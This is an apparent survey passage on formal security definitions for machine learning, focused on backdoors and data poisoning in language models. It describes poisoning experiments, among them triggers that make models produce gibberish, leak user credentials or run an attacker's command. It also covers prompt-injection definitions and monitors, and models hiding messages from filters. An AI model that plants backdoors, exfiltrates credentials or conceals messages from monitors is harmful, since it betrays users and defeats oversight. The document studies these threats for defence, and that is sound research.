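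Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for AI systems that might behave well during training and badly afterwards. They acknowledge that the random-trigger rule fits this case poorly, because no attacker has to work with a randomly chosen trigger. They suggest variants of the game in which the defender gets more information about how the model was made, and note that access to the whole training process, including the training set, might be enough to find the trigger.

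### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The defender uses the suspect model to compute new answers that would be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

Suppose the right answer is 2x for every x between 0 and 1. The suspect model is correct almost everywhere, but an attacker has made it answer 9 at x = 0.5. The defender queries it at two random points, say 0.2 and 0.9, and gets 0.4 and 1.8. The straight line through these answers gives 1.0 at x = 0.5. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so a few bad answers don't change the result much. If the attacker also corrupted the answers near 0.5, that would defeat the common defence of averaging the model's answers around the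 input, but it wouldn't help much against this one.

The method needs no labelled examples for this step, but it magnifies small errors. With 100 input features, the basic version works only if the suspect model's error on most inputs is at most 1/2,000 of the error the defender will tolerate. Other versions handle polynomials and some yes-or-no functions, including small decision trees. The 2024 paper also shows that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

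Its model differs from defendability in what the attacker controls:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution and the true rule? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input to classify? | Chance | The attacker |
| What can the defender see? | The whole model | The model's answers to queries |
| What must the defender do? | Recognise the trigger | Give an answer the backdoor cannot noticeably influence |

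Recognising the trigger protects integrity by rejecting inputs, so false alarms reduce availability. The 2024 method returns an answer for every input. Its answers are accurate on average and may still be wrong for a particular input, but the attacker can't choose the error except within the stated tolerance.

In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks whether researchers can improve on existing formal notions of defendability, when defence is possible, and whether further training can remove backdoors. On the last question, the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can rebuild any network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. The institute also wants a natural class of models that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, which Christiano and colleagues left as a central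 challenge. It also asks whether undetectable backdoors need the special structure of the 2022 construction, and the 2026 results for deep networks and standard image classifiers suggest that much of it is unnecessary. The Alignment Project's *Information Theory and Cryptography* offers funding for this work from a pool of over £15 million. A companion agenda, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, asks for training methods that reliably remove backdoors planted through data, and for theory that links an attacker's influence to the worst harm it could cause.

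### What a definition has to assume about clean data

Knowing how many photographs the attacker could have altered can resolve some of the doubt about S'. If the limit is 100, at least 400 of the 500 dogs with red squares were already in S, and the square was a natural feature there. If the limit is 500, the square could be either a natural feature or the attacker's addition. A learner that resists every attack of that size can't base its answer on those 500 photographs alone. It must treat natural features that have equally little support, such as the markings of a rare breed, in the same way, so protecting integrity gives users worse answers on unusual inputs.

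Even with a budget, the definition only compares a model with the one trained on S. If the shelter's logo really was in S, the clean model may also label a horse with a red square as a dog, so the prediction is stable but wrong. The definition can count this as an integrity failure only if it specifies the correct label for a horse with a red square, and S may contain no such picture.

More trusted data helps only if it covers the relevant inputs. A thousand verified photographs without red squares will not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, but a few verified photographs of horses with red squares might. Without such examples, the company must assume something about the true rule, such as that a mark in the corner never changes which animal a picture shows. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 method similarly assumes that the true rule is close to a straight line. It also needs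 trusted labels, on the order of 400 for a tolerance of 5% (ignoring constants), to check that the suspect model is accurate on ordinary inputs.

If another firm trains the model, even a fully verified S and a known true rule are not enough. The definition must then either assume that the firm ran the agreed procedure with honestly generated random numbers, or treat those numbers as something an attacker can change.

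## A 2026 security game covering training and use

The backdoor definitions in the previous section each cover one kind of attacker. Cryptographers cover many kinds at once by writing a security game, whose rules list everything an attacker may see and change. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) describes many cryptographic definitions as games between an attacker and a hidden system. In a typical game for encryption, the attacker submits two messages, the system picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which one it was. Random guessing wins half the time, so the scheme is secure if no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often.

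Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026) applies this method to AI. In it, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, by Federico Villa, Betül Durak and colleagues, defines a game that covers attacks on training data and on later inputs. The game ends with a win or a loss and compares the attacker with a baseline, whereas the Berkeley games of 2010 add up a defender's costs.

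### The game step by step

An "AIOracle" is any system that first learns and then answers, such as a classifier, a chatbot or an agent that writes code to be run. Learning takes r rounds. A language model might have three: training on raw text, fine-tuning on labelled examples, and reinforcement learning from ranked answers. A set of permissions, ATK, determines what the attacker may do in the following game:

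1. The model starts empty.
2. At the start of each round i, the system draws training data, corpus_i, from a "source" that stands for all the information available.
3. The attacker, who can read the source, offers replacement data, corpus′_i. With permission to see the model, they first inspect the version from the previous round.
4. If the attacker has permission to alter this round's data, the system trains on corpus′_i. Otherwise it trains on corpus_i.
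5. After the last round, the attacker may have permission to inspect the finished model or to send it queries.
6. The attacker chooses a prompt, which is the user's request, and a context, which is other material the model reads, such as a web page. Without permission to supply context, the system leaves it empty.
7. The model produces a result.
8. The attacker loses if a predicate φ accepts the result, or if a predicate ψ rules that the win was trivial. Otherwise the attacker wins.

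The original and altered corpora correspond to S and S′ in the first section's template, but the game has no corruption budget or perturbation radius. Villa and colleagues describe the training permission as permission to add data, but their algorithm lets the attacker replace a round's entire corpus. The system always runs the training procedure itself, so the game does not cover a firm that tampers with the random numbers.

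### Completeness and advantage

The predicate φ takes a prompt, a context and a result, and accepts the result if it is correct, useful and harmless. For the company's spam filter, φ might accept a label if it matches company policy.

Completeness describes how well the system works without an attack. A system is p-complete if φ accepts its result with probability at least p, whatever efficient procedure chooses the prompt and context without access to the model. The attacker's advantage is

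$$\text{Adv}=\Pr[\text{attacker wins}]-(1-p),$$

and the system is secure, for given permissions and a given ψ, if no efficient attacker's advantage exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose the company's filter has p = 95%. A spammer plants ten harmless messages from one address in the training set and later sends an advert from that address. The spammer plays the game 1,000 times, with new training data each time. The advert reaches the inbox 700 times, but 50 of those wins count as trivial under ψ. The spammer therefore wins 65% of the games and has an advantage of 65% − 5% = 60 percentage points.

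If ψ voided no wins, the advantage would be 65 points. If ψ voided every win that followed a change to the training data, the advantage would be −5 points. The filter would then count as secure against this spammer even though 70% of the adverts got through.

A claim of security means little unless p is high, and high average accuracy doesn't guarantee a high p. A procedure that chooses prompts may choose the same one every time, so p can't exceed the success rate on the hardest prompt. For example, if honest training always produces a filter that misfiles one particular newsletter, p is zero. The baseline 1 − p is then 100%, so no attacker can have a positive advantage and the filter is secure by definition.

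### Which wins are trivial

An attacker could replace the training texts with ones stating that elephants can fly, then ask the model whether they can. The model would answer yes, and φ would reject the answer. Villa and colleagues use this example of a trivial win to explain why they need ψ. The model has learned from its data, as a learner should. If such wins counted, only a system that ignored its training data could be secure against an attacker who may rewrite all of it.

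This exclusion can't be part of φ, because φ doesn't depend on the training data: "yes" is the wrong answer whoever wrote the training texts. The predicate ψ therefore applies to the trace, the full record of the game. If the attacker may not alter any training data, ψ never voids a win. Otherwise, according to the paper, ψ should depend on the change from corpus_i to corpus′_i in each round, along with the prompt, context and result.

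The altered data alone would not show whether an attacker poisoned the training set, because the photographs of dogs with red squares could have come from the attacker or from the animal shelter. If they came from the shelter, the attacker only found an error the model already had. Whoever runs the game can tell the two cases apart, because the system drew the original data in step 2.

How the definition treats poisoning therefore depends on ψ, but the paper gives no rule for ψ beyond naming the factors it should reflect. The paper's backdoor example shows how much this leaves open. An attacker adds bomb-making instructions to web pages containing a recipe for a Swiss dish, and the trained model gives those instructions when someone asks for the recipe. Villa and colleagues treat this as a real attack, but it has the same structure as the elephant example, since in both cases the attacker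 plants an answer and then asks the question.

Two simple rules, neither of them from the paper, give different verdicts:

| ψ voids a win if | Elephants, all texts replaced | Recipe, ten pages in a million altered | Ten planted messages in 1,000, then an advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| the attacker changed more than 1% of the data | void | counts | counts |
| the altered data pair the prompt with the same answer | void | void | counts |

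The 1% rule adds a corruption budget and makes the game resemble targeted poisoning, except that the attacker also chooses the test input. Under this rule, the elephant attack would count as a real win if corrupting 0.9% of the texts were enough. The other rule excludes the recipe attack, but an attacker could easily get around it by planting the claim that all animals with large ears can fly.

The cryptographers Rogaway and Zhang warn in *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions* that ruling out trivial wins can produce "complex or unconvincing definitions". They propose discounting an attack only to the extent that the scheme's correctness requirement makes it inevitable. Under the same rule for learning, ψ would void a win if every learner that met the completeness requirement would have given the same answer after training on the altered data.

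This doesn't work with Villa and colleagues' definition of completeness, which applies to one fixed source. In a world where elephants can't fly, a learner with the answer "no" built in can be complete, so the answer "yes" is never inevitable. The rule needs a range of possible worlds that the learner must be able to learn about, which learning theory provides with its class of classifiers. In the earlier threshold example, the attacker could make two thresholds look equally plausible, and no learner could be right in both cases. Such an attack succeeds against every learner, but only given a particular attacker's budget and class of classifiers, so a definition has to state both.

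Comparing the two corpora also doesn't show whether the poisoning caused the error. A spammer might plant ten messages to no effect, then send an advert that the clean filter would have let through. To exclude such wins, ψ would have to include training a second filter on the original data. Subtracting 1 − p doesn't remove them, because that baseline is for an attacker who chooses a message without seeing the filter, and the spammer may be allowed to inspect it.

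### One predicate for three security properties

The game uses a single test, φ, for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A wrong answer, a useless answer and an answer that reveals a customer's data all fail φ. A designer can include another requirement by adding a condition to φ, and any theorem about the game then covers that requirement.

Some real failures cross the usual boundaries between security categories. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an overloaded generative system may silently switch to a smaller model or stop looking up documents, so an availability failure looks like lower quality. If φ requires useful answers, it can count this as a failure. Poisoning can also affect confidentiality. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites findings that poisoned data can make it much easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training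 set.

However, nobody can compute φ in general. Villa and colleagues call it "not implementable" because no algorithm can decide whether an answer is useful or harmless in every context. Earlier definitions also assumed a true label from outside the learner, but for an email, the company's staff can supply that label. For a general assistant, φ depends on the developer's aims. Villa and colleagues accept that if a developer intends its model to say that elephants can fly, that answer meets the objectives.

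*AgentSecBench* (2026) makes the opposite choice. It has separate games for hidden instructions in documents, leaks between customers' records, and misuse of tools. In the first, the attacker's text contains an instruction to repeat a random marker, and the attack succeeds if the marker appears in the model's output. Anyone can check the result, but a model that passes this test could still obey other harmful instructions. The attacker is also not allowed to change the model's parameters.

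#### Confidentiality

Some leaks cannot be detected from any single result. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, consider a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose Tuesday and Wednesday are free, and the assistant offers Tuesday if Thursday's appointment is an ordinary meeting but Wednesday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice of day reveals why the user is busy on Thursday. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these leaks. A φ that accepts every harmless-looking offer misses them for the same reason.

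Villa and colleagues treat the secrecy of training data differently, because they argue that it conflicts with learning. In a standard privacy game, an attacker supplies all but one of n training examples and two candidates for the last. The system trains on one candidate, and the attacker guesses which. If no attacker guesses correctly with probability above 1/2 + β, then a classifier of cats and dogs has

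$$p\le \tfrac12+n\beta.$$

The proof swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" in the training set one picture at a time. Each swap can change the probability of a given answer by at most 2β, so all n swaps can change it by at most 2nβ. But a classifier that learns from its labels must reverse its answers once every label is swapped. The proof assumes that the learner works equally well with the original labels and the swapped ones.

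With 1,000 pictures and attackers who guess correctly at most 50.01% of the time, p is at most 60%. If they can guess correctly 50.1% of the time, the formula gives a limit of 150%, which doesn't constrain p. The conflict is therefore with the strong secrecy that cryptographers usually demand, where β is far smaller than 1/n. This doesn't rule out weaker privacy, such as that of the randomised learner in the section on targeted poisoning. The same argument limits robustness to poisoning, because a learner isn't learning from the labels if no amount of relabelling could change its answers.

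#### Availability

Step 7 always produces a result, and φ does not depend on how long that took. A mail filter that took a day to process each message could therefore satisfy the definition. An outage is even harder to represent because it leaves no result to judge. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives such a case, a denial-of-service attack on a data centre, as its example of a threat to availability.

Other formal work keeps this requirement separate. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) requires that every user's prompt eventually gets a response. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) defines safety as a property of a single run, confidentiality by comparing two runs, and response as eventually giving a valid answer to every input. Its response condition has no deadline, so it would also allow the slow filter. Villa and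 colleagues could cover delay by making response time an input to φ and treating silence after a deadline as an unacceptable result.

That would not measure the scale of a failure. The attacker wins by causing one unacceptable result on a prompt of their choice. A poisoned filter that always blocks one rival's bid and a filter that blocks all good mail both give the attacker a win every time, so the attacker's advantage is the same in both cases. The company would lose a contract in the first case and its email in the second. The advantage therefore does not reflect NIST's distinction between targeted poisoning and general degradation, or the difference between harm to integrity and harm to availability.

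### Combining a proposer and a filter

The modular approach has one main theorem. Suppose φ combines two criteria, φ₁ and φ₂, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. A "creative" system proposes an answer that should satisfy φ₂, and a "boring" system decides whether the proposal satisfies φ₁. The user receives the proposal if the boring system accepts it, and an empty result otherwise.

Let the filter be p₁-complete with attackers' advantage at most a₁, and the proposer p₂-complete with advantage at most a₂. Villa and colleagues conclude that the combination satisfies

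$$p\ge p_1+p_2-1,\qquad \Pr[\text{attacker wins}]\le a_1+a_2+(1-p_1)+(1-p_2).$$

For example, if the filter has p₁ = 98% and a₁ = 1%, and the proposer has p₂ = 97% and a₂ = 2%, the combination is at least 95% complete and an attacker wins at most 8% of the time. The proof turns an attacker on the combination into an attacker on each part, and this new attacker simulates the other part. If the combination fails, one of the parts must have failed, so the failure probabilities add.

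The proof sketch misses a case in which neither part fails. Suppose a company's assistant answers suppliers' questions. The proposer always drafts a helpful reply, but half the drafts contain confidential prices, and the filter correctly rejects all of those. Both parts do their jobs perfectly, so the formula gives p = 100%, yet half the suppliers receive an empty reply. If φ rejects empty replies as unhelpful, the true value of p is 50% and the theorem is false. If φ accepts them, the theorem holds, but an assistant that only sends empty replies also scores 100%.

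One repair is to count the filter's correct rejections as failures when calculating the combination's failure rate. The proposer must then reliably satisfy both criteria on its own, which reduces the benefit of separating the criteria. An attacker could also try to cause rejections, much as the attacks on neural-network certifiers forced the certifiers to abstain.

The theorem also requires the filter to be right about any proposal an efficient procedure can find, so the filter may need to be about as complex as the proposer. Villa and colleagues discuss a 2025 result by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, in which a malicious model hides messages in its answers that no efficient filter can detect. They reply that such a model would not meet their completeness requirement, so the theorem assumes this danger is absent. In their executive summary, they recommend a proposer that cooperates by writing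 code with enough structure and documentation for the filter to verify.

A win against the whole system does not count under the theorem if it was trivial against either part. So if an attacker trivially poisons the proposer and the filter then makes a serious error of its own, the theorem gives no guarantee about that error.

### Rival definitions from 2026

Other formal definitions of 2026 are more specific about what counts as a violation, but they concentrate on attacks after training. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, replace a general φ with four questions about each action an agent takes:

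- Does the agent pursue an objective the user authorised?
- Does this action serve that objective?
- Did the instruction come from an authenticated source?
- Does the flow of information respect access permissions?

Answering these questions requires ideal functions that may be impossible to implement perfectly, such as one that identifies which input caused an action. The framework covers confidentiality and integrity but excludes manipulation during training. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) instead attaches labels to data and guarantees that an input can influence a result only if its label is the same as the result's or lower.

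Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids φ by comparing the real agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent never obeys instructions hidden in untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an attacker could also learn from the reference agent everything they can learn from the real one.

Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gets the calendar by hiding the instruction "send your calendar" in an email. This doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information. If the attacker also gets a password reset code this way, that counts as a leak, because no email could make the reference agent send one. This comparison with the reference agent fills the role intended for ψ and is fully defined.

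Dongol also gives computer-checked proofs that an agent is secure in this sense if it permanently loses every tool a hidden instruction could use before it first reads untrusted content. The result covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single tool call, and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. Within those limits, the attacker may choose how the model behaves, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the model's training data were clean.

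Neither Dongol's definition nor a low p in the 2026 game guarantees availability. Under Dongol's definition, a monitor that blocks every action makes any agent secure, because the reference agent can't do anything either. Dongol therefore requires a separate check that the agent completes its tasks.

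## Poisoned language models as a test of the definitions

The 2026 security game depends on a test of whether an answer is acceptable, and nobody can compute that test for a general assistant. But some failures of a language model are easy to recognise, and researchers have used one of them to measure how much training data an attacker needs to control. In October 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) with UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They planted it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents.

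### 250 documents among billions of words

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

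To measure the effect, they had the models continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was on average as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes, while continuations without the trigger stayed coherent.

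The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training on example conversations that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little as the total number of examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, again over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The formula they fitted to those results implies that a hundred times as much data raises the number needed by only about five.

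The number does depend on how the developer trains the model. In the GPT-3.5 tests, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers made each training update smaller. Later training on clean data also weakened the backdoors. For a model poisoned to switch to German, further training on German questions with English answers reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. The study did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the full process of turning a pretrained model into an assistant, and its largest model was small compared with commercial systems.

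### A share and a count give opposite answers

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the smallest and largest training sets, and with the 600-million-parameter model's standard training set. The last column gives the number of such documents that an attacker who controlled 0.001% of the tokens could plant.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.001% share |
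|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 36 |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1,550 |

In the experiments, the number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed about the same from the smallest training set to the largest, so the share it needed fell about 43-fold. Large models therefore look far more fragile when corruption is measured as a share. Earlier pretraining studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If an attack had needed that share, it would have taken about 3,600 documents to poison the smallest training set and 155,000 to poison the largest, and large models would have been much safer. A developer who promised robustness to 0.001% corruption might keep that promise for the smallest model, where 0.001% is fewer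 than 100 documents, but would break it for the largest.

Poisoning is better measured by the number of poisoned documents than by their share of the training data, because the number is what limits the attacker. Anthropic argues that assuming a fixed share is unrealistic, since for large models it implies volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in a web page's comments has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set, so getting 250 documents in would take roughly 190,000 attempts. That number does not grow just because the developer trains on more text.

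The poisoned share of the training data is still a natural measure for attacks that aim to lower quality everywhere. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models a training set as many separate things to learn, where each example has a fixed chance of being poisoned. If each thing has ten examples and 0.1% of examples are poisoned, about 1% of the things will have a poisoned example, however large the training set is.

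Clean documents fail to dilute a backdoor at least partly because they don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against what the attacker teaches about it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text. The result does not contradict the 2021 theorem that a vanishing share of poison can be harmless, because that theorem concerns specially designed learners and test inputs drawn from ordinary data, and a trigger phrase is not ordinary data. Levine and Feizi's vote could in principle resist 250 planted documents, but the developer would need more than 500 language models to keep the affected models in a minority, even if all the unaffected ones agreed.

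Counting documents has its own weakness because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page bigger. The dictionary attacks on SpamBayes exploited the same weakness with very long messages. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack's success depends on how many successive training updates include poisoned examples, since the examples were less effective when many were packed into each update.

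### What later experiments changed

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data have different effects. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. The share determined whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among successfully poisoned models, 31 of 36 leaked credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

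More clean data can even strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

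Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training on the poison alone links German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the name. In a simple regression model, the strength of the habit on prompts with the name is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

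where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 as the clean task becomes more like the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6%, so a minimum count remains.

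This complicates any test of a corruption budget. In a training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the German habit peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and disappeared when all of it was. A tester who poisoned as much data as the budget allowed and saw no effect might miss an attack that poisoned less. The template from the first section covers the smaller attack, because it is also within the budget. But a batch of examples that is harmless in one training set may be harmful in a larger one, so a guarantee for the first set does not extend to the second.

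Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. They also cite cases where clean data weakens the effect of poisoned data. In one, corrupting less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to install a general backdoor.

Whether 250 documents are enough also depends on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent produce a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and then trained the agent on clean data in the usual way. None of their five models produced the command with 250 poisoned documents, but many did with roughly 500,000, which made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt that contained the trigger, and at least one attempt succeeded on 13.1% of these prompts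 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion.

All three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same proportion of poison, so both the number and the share of poisoned examples were constant. The average success rate still rose sevenfold, although the smaller models varied widely between runs. A limit on either the number or the share of poisoned examples therefore cannot describe how robustness changes with scale unless the definition also specifies the learner and the behaviour to be prevented.

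The backdoor in the largest model barely changed during later training, with success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. In contrast, Souly and colleagues almost removed the German backdoor. One difference is that their clean examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer could choose such examples only after learning what that behaviour was.

### Whether triggered gibberish harms integrity or availability

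Anthropic calls the gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack, and suggests that someone might put the trigger on websites to make models unusable when they retrieve those pages. If the company from the earlier sections uses a language model to summarise bids, and a bidder inserts the trigger into a rival's bid, the model produces gibberish. The attacker has caused a wrong output, so integrity fails, and the staff do not get a usable summary, so availability fails too.

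The harm is mostly to availability. Nobody would mistake random tokens for a summary, so the output works like an unwanted abstention, and the staff can still read the bid themselves. A backdoor that produced a fluent summary with the wrong price would harm integrity more, and the service would seem to be working. If the attacker types the trigger into their own conversation, the output is still wrong, but no legitimate user loses anything.

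Published classifications differ on this case. NIST groups backdoors with integrity attacks, although its description of an availability breakdown also fits if the trigger reaches other users. Papernot and colleagues describe availability attacks as preventing access to meaningful outputs, which fits directly. The 2006 Berkeley definition of an availability attack does not fit, because it requires errors so frequent that the whole system is useless, and these models behave normally without the trigger.

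Perplexity detects this particular failure well, but it can't settle the question because a fluent false summary would score about the same as a true one.

### Answers that run to the limit

Poisoning can also make a model write far too much. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long, repetitive answer. On 100 test requests to repeat something, the average answer grew from 489 tokens to 16,384, the most the model could produce. On two sets of ordinary questions, quality scores did not change and answers stayed about the same length. The smaller GPT-4o mini gave similar results.

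These models are now old, but the experiment is an awkward case for both budgets. The attacker controlled only one example, the smallest possible count, but it made up 10% of the data, which is a very large share.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the harm as higher costs and slower responses, which reduce availability for legitimate users. The person who sends the request may be the attacker, and the people harmed are others waiting for the same computers. A definition that judges each answer separately will therefore miss most of the damage. The long answers were also often wrong, because the poisoned models ignored the number of repetitions in the request, but correcting that number would not help the people waiting. A cap on length limits the computation each answer can use, but it also cuts short the answers of users who need a long one.

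### Why security goals have become harder to define

These experiments work because the researchers chose failures that a program can detect. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most security goals for language models can't be checked this way. An attack on an image classifier has a clear aim, to cause the wrong label, and a conventional limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A language model has no single task. Its developer wants helpful and harmless answers, but people disagree about which answers qualify.

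Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that the judge can be wrong and can itself be attacked. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge may get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful outputs.

Limits on the attack are also hard to choose. The pixel limit exists because a larger change might turn a cat into a dog, which would change the correct label. Instructions for building a weapon are unacceptable whatever the request was, so there is no original input to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. They must then exclude the trivial wins described in the previous section, which reveal nothing, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplies.

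The third part of the argument, that language models' data lack clear boundaries, matters most here. Training sets cover much of the public web, contain many copies and near-copies, and are rarely published. Rando and colleagues give the example of a model that can recount the plot of *Harry Potter*. It may never have been trained on the book, because summaries and reviews also contain the plot. For the same reason, researchers can seldom be sure that the test data they set aside are new to the model.

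#### Measuring the distance between training sets

Every corruption budget assumes that someone could list the differences between the clean set S and the corrupted set S'. Suppose an attacker edits one encyclopedia article and 200 other websites copy it. The attacker made one change, but the web now has 201 corrupted documents, and a developer who removes duplicates before training may be left with one. Whether a guarantee against 100 changed documents covers this attack depends on whether the developer counts before or after removing duplicates.

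It is also unclear what S is. A firm that publishes 1,000 flattering pages about its product may be poisoning future models or only advertising. The pages are identical in both cases, as with the animal shelter's red logo. Even if researchers agreed on S, they would have to train a model on it to find out what that model would output, and Rando and colleagues say this training can cost millions of dollars.

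A single budget also can't cover training in several stages, because the stages differ so much in their sensitivity to poisoning. Making a model produce gibberish took 250 documents in pretraining, while making it switch to German took 50 to 90 examples in fine-tuning, and making it repeat itself endlessly took one. A usable definition would need a separate limit for each stage. Villa and colleagues' game treats the stages separately but sets no such limits.

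#### Text that a model reads while in use

An assistant that searches the web reads pages written by strangers. The perturbation radius ε measures how far an attacker has changed an input from its original, but a page that the attacker wrote from scratch has no original. A definition could instead limit which parts of the input the attacker controls and allow any text in those parts.

The same page can also serve as both training data and test input if a developer collects it for training and the finished model later retrieves it. Publishing the page then uses both budgets, although the template limits them separately. Goel and colleagues' streaming model allows for this double use, but it relies on true labels, which web pages lack.

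In other cases the attacker does not have to change the test input. The most effective trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was a type of file path that a user might mention in an honest request, and the trigger in *SilentCall* was the date. Setting ε to zero therefore excludes only backdoors whose trigger someone has to insert into the test input.

### Objections and narrower goals

One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that the goals only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing one dangerous output in every context may be simpler than classifying every image correctly. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can divide a harmful request into harmless questions. A third objection is that filters and monitors around a model may reduce failures enough. They accept that these protect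 users, but warn that outsiders struggle to test complicated and secret defences. For scientific work they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, even though the pixel problem remains unsolved after a decade.

The 2026 experiments on agents show that such problems exist for language models too. Sending a user's credentials to a stranger is an action, so a monitor can check for it before it happens. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend caught every malicious action in a test with 10,007 actions and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The malicious action was the same in every case and only the conversation differed, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle other malicious actions. The false alarms also reduce availability. If they were independent, an agent that needed 40 legitimate actions to finish a task would be interrupted at least once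 about half the time.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. In the Berkeley game, the order is reversed. But moving second helps the defender only if inspection can find something. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose that stated the planted rule as a fact, so a filter would have little to detect. A defender who trains a model on a suspicious batch alone may also find nothing, because in Clarke and colleagues' experiments the backdoor appeared only after they added the clean data.
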